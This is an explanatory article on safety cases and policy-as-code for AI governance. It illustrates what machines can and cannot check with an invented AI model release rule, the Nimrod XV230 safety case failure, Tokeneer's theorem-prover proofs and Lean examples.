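# Machine-checkable safety cases and policy-as-code for AI governance

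## What safety cases and policy-as-code are, and what a machine can check in them

A safety case is an organised argument, based on evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and medical devices, and since 2024 AI researchers and developers have adopted the idea for their most capable models. Policy-as-code is a newer practice that developed in cloud computing. An organisation writes a rule in a language that software can evaluate, and a program tests each request, configuration or record against it. A safety case for a reactor runs to many documents, while a coded rule may take three lines. Both put a statement about a system into a form that a computer can at least partly check, and the value of a "pass" depends on how much of the statement the computer can check.

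### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, including calculations, experimental results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, along with its assumptions and limits.

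An explicit argument distinguishes a safety case from older methods. Standards generally list the evidence a manufacturer must produce without stating the reasoning behind it. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software without an explicit rationale for them (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). Whoever writes a safety case may choose the evidence but has to explain why it is enough.

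An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or compliance with a law, and a safety case is one type of assurance case. The definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment", so a case for one setting does not carry over to another.

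British nuclear engineers began to write safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Every UK nuclear site licence now requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The offshore industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of their adoption, although other changes may explain some or all of the fall. The US Food and Drug Administration expects a safety case with submissions for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients. England also requires safety cases for residential buildings of at least seven storeys or 18 metres, which the government covers in its guidance *Preparing a safety case report*.

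### Two notations and a file format

Early safety cases were long prose documents, and reviewers had trouble finding the argument in them. Three British researchers who studied industrial cases in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference each one to follow its reasoning. Engineers therefore began to draw the argument as a diagram, with statements in boxes and arrows showing which statements support others.

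Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the safety consultancy Adelard, has separate boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples of each: "Unit testing is complete" is a claim, considering the safety of each subsystem is a way to argue, and a hardware reliability report is evidence. An author may leave out the argument box and link a claim directly to its support when the reasoning is simple or the audience knows it well.

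Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, builds an argument from six kinds of element. A goal states a claim, a strategy describes a step of reasoning, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. The other three record context, assumptions and justifications. One example in the standard is a strategy of arguing that engineers have eliminated every hazard, which assumes that they have identified all the credible ones. GSN also limits how elements can support each other. Goals, strategies and solutions can support a goal, but only goals can support a strategy, so evidence cannot support a strategy directly. No chain of support may loop back on itself. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says these rules give a clear record of what the author asserts, which readers can then challenge, though drawing an argument in GSN does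 not make it true.

Software tools need a common data model to exchange safety-case diagrams. The Object Management Group (OMG), a computing-standards consortium, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines the kinds of item a file may contain and how they may connect. SACM has separate models for arguments, for the artifacts that serve as evidence and for terminology. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases* relates SACM to GSN and CAE, so an assessor does not need the tool the author used to draw the case. The formal version of SACM dates from October 2023, and OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) adds a beta of the next version.

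A case in this format is machine-readable only in the sense that software can process it; the text inside each box is still ordinary English. Rushby also complains that GSN and CAE leave the exact meaning of some elements, including assumptions, undefined or up to the particular tool. Two people can therefore interpret the same diagram differently.

### Rules that software can run

Policy-as-code, by contrast, starts with a rule narrow enough to have an exact meaning. In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which a policy engine takes in the coded rules and a description of a request or system, then returns a decision such as allow, warn or deny. In their example, an organisation wants every server it rents from Amazon to carry a label for auditing and cost tracking. The engine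 reads the plan for new servers and lists any without the label before they are created.

The most widely used engine in that study was Open Policy Agent, a free program with its own rule language, Rego. It accounted for 62% of the policy files in the 399 projects that Foalem and colleagues examined. The engine only returns a decision, such as "deny", and other software has to enforce it. Roughly five of the projects concerned AI (about 1% were for running machine-learning systems and 0.2% for AI research), though the sample covers only open-source projects that were active in 2024.

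Compliance-as-code is policy-as-code that takes its rules from a law or standard and produces evidence for an auditor when it runs. Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2025), in *Understanding Everything as Code*, found no universally accepted definition of the term. They classify OSCAL, a US data format for security requirements and their assessment, as compliance-as-code.

### A 90-day rule, and a model that slips through it

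Suppose an AI company adopts this policy: no model may be released unless it passed a safety evaluation in the last 90 days. In the programming language Python it could look like this:

```python
def may_release(record):
    age = (record.release_date - record.evaluation_date).days
    return record.evaluation_result == "pass" and 0 <= age <= 90
```

The second line counts the days from the evaluation to the release. The third returns "true" only if the result is a pass and the count is from 0 to 90. Even here the programmer had to settle two points that the English sentence leaves open. Day 90 is included, and the days are counted from the date of the evaluation, not the date of the report about it.

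Take two invented models, Heron and Plover, both due for release on 1 December 2026.

| | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Evaluation date | 20 October 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Evaluation result | pass | pass |
| Age of evaluation | 42 days | 109 days |
| Output of the rule | true | false |

The rule allows Heron's release and requires a new evaluation for Plover. But on 10 November the company trained Heron further on new data and named the result version 2.1, which neither record includes. The October evaluation ran on version 2.0, so nobody has tested the version about to be released. Plover has not changed since August. Although the code has no bug, the rule blocks Plover, whose evaluation still describes it, and allows the release of Heron on an outdated evaluation.

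Requiring the evaluated version to match the released version fixes this, and Heron then fails the check, as it should. But the company could still connect the model to new tools, rewrite its standing instructions or remove a content filter without changing the version number. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would detect a swapped model but not new tools. The term "safety evaluation" is also loose, since a test for rude language would satisfy the code just as well as a test for help with biological weapons. Each gap is easy to close once somebody notices it, but noticing it takes knowledge of how AI systems change, which the three lines of code don't contain.

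Paper safety cases in the nuclear industry can have the same fault. ONR lists a mismatch with the actual state of the facility as one symptom of a poor safety case, for instance because operators have modified the plant or it has aged.

### Five questions about a passed check

Heron's record got through everything that the code tested, so it helps to take apart what "passed" can mean.

A *form check* tests whether a document has all the required parts, of the right types, with only permitted links between them. For Heron, it would check that the evaluation date is in fact a date. GSN's grammar suits this kind of test because a program can easily find errors such as a strategy that links directly to evidence or a goal that supports itself. Completeness matters because missing data can hide a violation. When a rule in Open Policy Agent refers to a missing field, the result is "undefined", not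 "false", and a rule that looks for violations may then find none. In the project's tutorial, a rule forbids the insecure http protocol on any server that the internet can reach, and one server in the sample data breaks it. If the port that joins this server to the public network is deleted from the record, the rule no longer reports the violation, even though the real server is still connected.

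A well-formed safety case can also have a thin argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case in CAE that put evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Adelard's rules permit this where the reasoning is simple, but a form check can't determine whether it was simple in this case.

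An *inference check* tests whether the conclusion follows logically from the premises. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers show that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, and conclude that it is safe. That follows only if there are no other modes of operation. Rushby proposes dividing every case into two kinds of step. Where claims support a further claim, the step should be strict deduction, which a theorem prover (a program that verifies logical proofs) can help to check. Where evidence supports a claim, people judge whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as settled. Rushby called the demand for strict deduction radical and left open whether it would work in practice. Applied to Heron, strict deduction would require stating a hidden premise, that every model with a pass from the last 90 days is safe to release. A theorem prover can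 show that the argument needs this premise, but not whether the premise is true.

An *evidence check* compares a measured result with a stated condition, such as whether 42 is no more than 90 or whether a score reaches the threshold. This is the kind of check computers do best, and it is most of what the three lines do. People still choose the threshold and the test. In Heron's record, the word "pass" stands for the whole evaluation, including which questions the testers asked the model and how many failures they tolerated.

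Anyone with access to the file could have typed that word, so the authenticity of the evidence needs its own test. A *provenance check* establishes where evidence came from and whether anyone has altered it. It commonly uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which no longer matches if the file changes. In *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025) build a scheme for sharing data and models around such proofs. A user who wants to work with a protected dataset gathers the required signatures, a policy engine verifies them and issues a permit, and the computer that controls access to the dataset acts only on that permit. A signature identifies the key holder but doesn't show that the result is sound, since a careless or dishonest laboratory can sign a worthless one.

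Software can do part of each of these four checks. The fifth question, *validation*, is whether the coded rule or claim means what the requirement means and fits the real system. Heron's record had every field the rule used, the output followed from the data, 42 was less than 90, and the testers could have signed their result in good faith. Yet the policy was meant to prevent releases like this one. Software can also help with validation, for example by generating unusual records for a person to review, but someone who knows the requirement's purpose has to decide which answers are right. The problem is often that the record leaves out a relevant fact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a typical coded rule for data access tests facts about the user, the device and the resource, but has no field for the action the user wants to take.

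### Why encode at all, and what could go wrong

The arguments for encoding are practical. Two officials may read the same sentence differently, but an engine gives the same answer to the same record every time. Kassem and colleagues count consistency and fewer human errors among the gains. Writing the code also exposes gaps early, as with the question about day 90. The check can then run again after every change to the model with little extra work, so a stale approval can be caught before the next annual review. Audits may also go faster. An auditor can test all the records instead of a sample, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects an explicit argument structure to help developers and assessors agree sooner.

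The main worry is that people will take a passed check for a safe system. Long before policy engines, safety engineers called this "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, report the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. They add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Rushby points to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a claim and not for problems with it. He recommends that reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Automation could make confirmation bias worse. Safety cases were introduced partly to end a box-ticking mentality among companies that run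 dangerous plants, but a policy engine automates box-ticking, and it would show the same pass for Heron whether or not anyone had tested version 2.1.

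## The Nimrod aircraft: a complete safety case that missed the hazard

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had entered service in 1969, and its safety case was about 18 months old. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

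### A hot pipe and a fuel overflow

The fire began in a compartment next to a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that the crew could not reach the compartment and that it had no automatic fire suppression. The cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air from the engines, ran through the compartment.

Three design changes had created the hazard over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the UK's regulator of military flying, a valve forward of the compartment could expel fuel, which ran back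 along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again through joints and seals.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so this account rests on photographs, recording equipment and later analysis. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The faults in the safety case don't depend on the cause, because they concern how the aircraft was built, maintained and flown.

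### How the case came to be signed

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

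BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the reports only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

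Neither of the other two organisations noticed. The ministry team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading any of them. The ministry team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not.

He traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case only had to document what everyone already knew. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, says that constant reorganisation and a target of cutting output costs in the ministry's logistics organisation by 20% also distracted the Nimrod team's leaders from the safety case.

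### A rule that would have stopped the handover

Software could easily have caught the open hazards. Suppose that the ministry had received the list of hazards as structured data and had run this test before anyone signed:

```python
def may_sign_off(hazards):
    return all(h.status == "closed" and h.risk_rating is not None
               for h in hazards)
```

The function returns "true" only if every hazard is closed and has a risk rating. In 2004 it would have returned "false", regardless of what anyone said at the meetings. That result would have been useful because the people who signed did not know how much work was missing.

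But the ministry team later gave H73 a rating. Once someone had entered "tolerable" and closed the hazard, the same function would have accepted it. The rule would have delayed the signature and made somebody look at H73 again, but it couldn't have ensured a proper review, and a team short of time might have just rushed to fill in the missing entries.

The other defects differ in how much software would have needed to know.

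| Defect in the safety case | What software would have needed to flag it |
|---|---|
| Hazards left open or unclassified | The list of hazards |
| Safeguards without supporting evidence | The list of hazards, with a required link from each safeguard to its evidence |
| A fuel-leak rate far below experience | Maintenance records in a comparable form |
| A fire-suppression system that did not exist | An accurate equipment list for each compartment |
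| A duct described as in use only at engine start | Operating procedures or temperature readings |
| No entry for fuel overflowing from the valve | Incident reports, and a way to recognise an unlisted hazard in them |
| H73 rated "tolerable" | The engineering judgement that was missing |
| The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" | A written statement of the belief, which the case took for granted |

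A form check covers the first two rows, but a safety case can pass it and still have a gap. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose list of "traps" the Military Aviation Authority summarises, gives the example of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram that cites the hazard log as evidence for the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. The diagram passes the form check because this type of link from claim to evidence is permitted. But the log is full of open entries, and a reader has to open it to find that out.

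The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between pipes, at once in a million flying hours. In 1988, the Nimrod fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year. If the figure was a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. An automated evidence check could catch this discrepancy if the safety case were connected to the maintenance records, but nobody had connected them or asked the maintainers.

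A provenance check would have passed the sign-offs, because the signatures came from the organisations that were supposed to sign. A document system could have recorded that QinetiQ's staff never opened the reports, which would be useful to an auditor, but a record that someone opened a file doesn't show that they read it.

An inference check can partly address the "safe anyway" belief. As a strict deduction, the argument needs a premise such as "an aircraft that has flown successfully for 30 years has no serious undiscovered hazard". The argument would not pass a theorem prover without this premise, and most engineers would probably hesitate to sign it once they saw it written down. The statistical evidence is weak too. A million flying hours without a particular kind of accident are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about three such accidents per million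 hours. Part of the record also came from before the aircraft had its permanent refuelling equipment, which dated only from about 1989. The invented model Heron, released on the evaluation of its previous version, had the same problem. The record also included a warning in November 2004, when the duct to the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while work on the safety case was still going on.

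The safety case failed worst at validation. It listed fire detection and suppression as a safeguard in the compartment where the fire started, but that compartment had neither. It also implied that insulation kept the ducts from igniting fuel, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. Air and ground crews could have explained that hot air routinely ran through the cross-feed duct in flight to supply the air conditioning. But operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, did not know that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

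Auditors could have found such errors by inspecting an aircraft. Haddon-Cave observed that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process and not the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who said that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. Automated checks would make the paper trail quicker to follow, which could give auditors more time to inspect the aircraft, but auditors could also skip the inspection because the checks had passed.

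### Fallacies in other safety cases

The Nimrod case was unusually bad, but faulty reasoning also appears in safety cases not linked to any disaster. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight read three industrial safety cases to see how often the arguments were fallacious. They found a significant number of fallacies, which followed common themes, and classified them to help developers and regulators write and review arguments. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) presented a version of this work, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, at a system safety conference a few weeks before XV230 was lost.

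A theorem prover catches errors of logical form, as in the security argument for an entry system called Tokeneer, but it misses errors that depend on what the words mean or what the author left out. For example, "The compartment has fire suppression, fire suppression makes a fire there tolerable, so a fire there is tolerable" is valid logic, but its first premise is false. Most of the errors in the Nimrod safety case were of this second kind, so a prover would have missed them.

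*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes using software to look for fallacies, because reviewers do this by hand and their expertise is expensive. Such a tool could point a reviewer to a suspicious step, but it would still need reliable information about the aircraft to know that the compartment had no fire suppression.

### Does arguing for safety make people blind to danger?

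Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies system safety, objects to asking people to argue that a system is safe, because the task invites confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely echo Haddon-Cave's. He called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers argue that a platform is safe when they should examine what might make it unsafe. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and bringing the work in-house. That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

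The usual reply is that authors can manage bias by recording defeaters and answering them, and that independent reviewers can look for more. Rushby, who accepts that an assurance case can never be unequivocal proof, devotes much of his discussion to such methods. For the Nimrod, a good defeater would have been "fuel may enter this compartment while the duct is hot". Software can track defeaters just as it tracks hazards, and block sign-off while any remain unanswered. But somebody has to think of them first, and the people who assumed that the Nimrod was safe had little reason to look for them.

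Independent review has a similar weakness, since the Nimrod case nominally had an independent adviser. Kelly argues that the method works only if the reviewers are as skilled at criticising a case as its writers are at building one. Reviewers also need time to read the case.

Experts disagree about how serious the bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case without it is extremely difficult or even impossible. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in the 2014 thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew. He noted that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment to safety-case regulators and to civil aviation authorities, which certify aircraft differently. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason to question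 Leveson's objection. Manufacturers want approval under any system, so some of the bias may come from that rather than from the safety case.

### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but one failure can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm. The lesson of the review is disputed. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, a text on the MIT Energy Initiative's website, treats the loss as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. It reports that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave condemned the paperwork, but he also called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident and wanted to keep safety cases in a leaner form.

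Accident statistics have not settled whether safety cases reduce accidents. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. Leveson's claim also seems to conflict with the sharp fall in reportable offshore accidents in the UK that Rushby cites. Both can be true, because Leveson compares industries, while Rushby's figures compare years within one industry. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. For example, offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, which may explain some of the difference between industries.

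NASA has paid for two reviews of assurance cases. In the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and surveyed the methods for evaluating them. Their second review was *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite it for the many benefits that proponents claim. They reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They add that people could ask the same questions about other safety activities.

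Safety cases rarely make predictions that anyone can score, which is one obstacle to better evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites published criticisms, by Graydon and Holloway among others, that safety cases do not capture confidence and uncertainty well. The Nimrod's leak rate was an exception because it was a number that maintenance records could have refuted within months.

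Researchers could test the method more directly by planting known hazards in a design, having some teams write and review a safety case for it while others use a conventional checklist, and counting the hazards each group finds. This would measure how well people find hazards in documents, but at Kinloss the crews already had much of the missing knowledge, and the people who wrote the safety case had not asked them for it.

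## The Tokeneer entry system: a security argument checked by a theorem prover

The Nimrod safety case had errors that a reader could find only by asking the crews or inspecting the aircraft. Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, is a much easier subject for machine checking. It is small, its developers described its behaviour mathematically, and anyone can download their documents. If software can check any whole security argument, it should be able to check Tokeneer's.

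### A card, a fingerprint and a latch

A visitor to the room puts a smart card into a reader beside the door. The card holds three certificates, which give the visitor's identity, clearance level and fingerprint pattern. Tokeneer cross-checks them, scans the visitor's fingerprint and unlocks the door once the visitor has removed the card. It may also write an authorisation certificate to the card, which lets the visitor skip the fingerprint check next time. Guards can override the lock, other administrators can change the settings from a floppy disk, and an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long.

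Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE built Tokeneer in the early 2000s. They specified it in Z, a mathematical notation, and wrote the program in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. After an independent assessment it reached the fifth of seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Researchers have used it as a benchmark ever since.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and can find many of the steps itself. Praxis had argued for Tokeneer's security properties partly in prose, so readers had to judge that part of the argument for themselves.

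### One requirement from English to proof

The model in Isabelle has 60 variables, which record things like the state of the latch and the last card that Tokeneer read, and 38 main operations that change them. Each operation has a condition and a list of changes. In simplified notation, the operation that lets a visitor in looks like this:

```text
UnlockDoorOK
  when  status = waitingRemoveTokenSuccess
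        and userTokenPresence = absent
  do    unlock the latch and set its timers
        status  := quiescent
        display := doorUnlocked
```

The first of Tokeneer's six security requirements, SFR1, is that Tokeneer must possess a suitable card if the latch is unlocked. A visitor's card is suitable if it has a valid authorisation certificate, or if its other three certificates are valid and the fingerprint matched. An administrator's card is suitable if it has a valid authorisation certificate and the role "guard".

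Foster and colleagues turned this into a formula about the model, which amounts to the following:

```text
if    all the invariants hold
and   the latch is locked
and   the next operation will leave it unlocked
then  the visitor's three certificates are valid and the fingerprint matched
  or  the visitor's card has a valid authorisation certificate
  or  an administrator with the role "guard" is present
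```

The proof works backwards from the unlocked latch. For each operation, Isabelle calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that guarantees a given result. For example, if an instruction adds 1 to *x*, the weakest precondition of "*x* is greater than 5" is "*x* is greater than 4".

Only two operations can unlock a locked latch: the one above and a guard's override. For the visitor, the calculated condition is that Tokeneer was waiting for the visitor to remove the card and the card is now gone. That condition does not refer to a fingerprint, but an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever the machine does, establishes that whenever Tokeneer is in that waiting state, either the fingerprint matched or the card has a valid authorisation certificate. Isabelle proved that the operations preserve the invariants, so the invariants always hold if they hold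 at the start. Other invariants establish that only a guard can select the override and that the guard's role matches the one on the card. Together these facts imply the formula.

Praxis's specification lacked the fingerprint invariant. The company's engineers knew some invariants were missing or too weak, but they thought adding them would be "very time consuming" and would add little assurance. By 2020, proof software had improved enough for Foster and colleagues to add the missing ones and automate most of the work.

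### The theorem's place in the argument

An assessor wants to know whether Tokeneer meets the English requirement, and the theorem is about a formula. Foster and colleagues therefore built Isabelle/SACM, which puts the SACM file format for assurance cases inside Isabelle, so that a claim in plain English can link to a theorem. Their argument for SFR1 has five main parts:

- the claim that Tokeneer satisfies SFR1
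- a supporting claim that the formula is true in any state where the invariants hold
- the evidence for that supporting claim, which is the theorem, with a record that Simon Foster proved it in April 2019
- the theorem that the operations preserve the invariants, as context
- the claim that the formula is a valid rendering of SFR1

Foster and colleagues mark the last part, validation, as "assumed" because people have to settle it by review. Reviewers have real decisions to make about each of the three requirements that were proved.

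| Requirement in English | What Isabelle proved about the model | What a reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The latch is unlocked only if Tokeneer possesses a suitable card (SFR1) | Tokeneer had read a suitable card, or a guard was present, when the latch went from locked to unlocked | Whether Tokeneer still "possesses" a card that the visitor has already taken out |
| An alarm sounds whenever the door or latch is insecure (SFR3) | The internal alarm variable is on if the latch is locked, the door is open and a time limit has passed | Whether an open door is secure until the time limit, and whether a siren obeys the variable |
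| The settings change only while an administrator is logged on (SFR6) | No operation changes the settings while the administrator's card is absent | Whether having a card in the reader is the same as being logged on |

The formal versions look reasonable, and Tokeneer would be barely workable if visitors had to leave their cards in the reader. But each one required a decision that the English left open, just as the programmer of the 90-day release rule had to decide whether day 90 counts. The alarm theorem would also still hold if someone cut the wire to the siren.

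### What the tool guarantees

Isabelle/SACM guarantees that an assurance case is well-formed, consistent and traceable. It checks well-formedness as the author types, rejecting an inference with no conclusion, a link to a claim that doesn't exist, or an item of evidence where a claim should be. To keep the case consistent, Isabelle reruns the affected proofs when someone changes the model. If a proof fails, an error appears at every claim that depends on it. Traceability means that every reference to a theorem leads to a real theorem. An assessor can click from a requirement to its proof, rerun the proof, and see which claims are only assumed.

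When a step connects claims written in English, though, the tool checks only the step's form. In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, an earlier version of the work, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) explain that they deliberately kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic because they could not have expressed informal reasoning inside it.

A slip in the 2020 paper illustrates the limit. Each link in the format runs from a source to the target it supports. In the published listing, the link for SFR1 runs from the claim that Tokeneer meets the requirement to the claim that the formula is verified, which is backwards. The accompanying diagram makes the intended direction clear, and the proof itself is unaffected. But the tool reported no errors, because a link between two claims can run in either direction.

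The provenance record has a similar weakness. The proof file is dated 28 March 2019, but work on the proof is recorded as starting on 2 April. Someone may have created the file before starting the proof. However, the tool stores dates as text, so it would also accept an impossible order of events.

The 2019 paper says that assurance cases can "rarely" be fully formalised, and the 2020 paper changes this to "never". The reason given is that a proof is always about a model, and people have to use informal methods to establish that the model fits the real system. The three proofs, for instance, cover the specification but not the SPARK program that runs the door. Covering the program would take further proofs that each version of the design correctly implements the one before. Other researchers had already found defects in the program, some by testing it beyond normal use. Foster and colleagues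 consider these design problems that a revised benchmark could fix, for example by checking fingerprints on both sides of the door.

They could not prove the second requirement, that the door opens automatically only at or near a visitor's permitted hours. The formal version in Praxis's documents refers to an operation during which Tokeneer's internal clock does not advance, so a statement about the passage of time could be trivially true. This is probably the best evidence in the case study that formalising helps, because the proof attempt exposed a faulty formal statement that had been in the documents for over 15 years.

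### An argument that breaks when the design changes

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) takes a different approach for drones, using a tool that generates the assurance case itself. The tool reads a model of the system's architecture, which lists its components and their connections, along with logical rules written by the engineers. It then checks whether the rules hold for that design.

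One claim was that the drone's motor controller receives commands only from the ground station. The ground station encrypts its messages, so the rules follow each message back to the component that decrypts it:

1. A component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries either sensor data or decrypted messages.
2. A connection carries only decrypted messages if nothing can alter them on the way and the sender is either the decryption component or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.

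In the first design, Resolute traced the commands from the motor controller through navigation and telemetry to the decryption component, and the claim passed. In the second, a safety controller could bypass decryption and send messages directly to the drone. Resolute applied the same rules and marked the claim as failed, along with each step on the path to the bypass.

Resolute checks an argument more strictly than Isabelle/SACM does, because in Resolute the assurance case is itself a proof. It would reject a link that ran backwards. The method also scaled: the model of the real drone had seven times as many software components as the simplified one, but Gacek and colleagues had to change very few rules. Messages could travel in loops in the real design, though, and the rules above had to become more sophisticated.

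A failed claim still needs interpretation, because the bypass might be a security hole or a sensible way to keep control of a drone when its main software fails. A passed claim depends on the rules, and Resolute accepts any rules its users write. One rule treats a program's memory as protected if the model lists its operating system as "seL4", a system with mathematically verified security. Someone has to check that the drone actually runs seL4. The team was also developing tools to generate configuration data and connecting code from the same model, which would make the drone less likely to differ from the model. Gacek and colleagues say that whether the argument is acceptable ultimately depends on expert review.

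### Does formalising an argument help?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), the safety researcher Patrick Graydon examined the evidence that formalising the arguments in assurance cases improves them. He searched four digital libraries and found twenty papers that proposed or discussed doing so. Several claimed or suggested benefits, but none had substantial evidence of them, or even substantial evidence that real arguments suffer from the errors a prover can catch.

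Those are formal errors, such as assuming the conclusion or relying on contradictory premises. Greenwell and colleagues had recorded 45 instances of fallacies in three industrial safety cases, and Graydon classified none of them as strictly formal. The most common was using the wrong reasons to support a claim, followed by ambiguous language.

Ambiguity can get past a prover when one word has two meanings. Suppose that a hospital wants to use the invented AI model Heron to advise its doctors, and someone offers this argument: the hospital has approved Heron; an approved model may advise doctors; so Heron may advise doctors. In Lean, another theorem prover, it looks like this:

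```lean
axiom Model : Type
axiom Heron : Model
axiom Approved : Model → Prop
axiom MayAdvise : Model → Prop

axiom decision : Approved Heron
axiom rule : ∀ m, Approved m → MayAdvise m

theorem heron_allowed : MayAdvise Heron := rule Heron decision
```

The first four lines introduce the vocabulary, the next two state the premises, and the last derives the conclusion. Lean accepts the proof even though the premises refer to different approvals. The finance department approved the price, while the rule refers to approval by the hospital's safety board. Both premises use the symbol `Approved`, and Lean does not check what it stands for.

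Suppose that the hospital instead defines approval so that every use of the term has to name an office:

```lean
inductive Office where
  | finance
  | safetyBoard

axiom ApprovedBy : Office → Model → Prop

axiom decision : ApprovedBy .finance Heron
axiom rule : ∀ m, ApprovedBy .safetyBoard m → MayAdvise m
```

With these definitions in place of the old ones, Lean rejects the last line of the proof because the rule requires approval from the safety board, but the decision has approval from finance.

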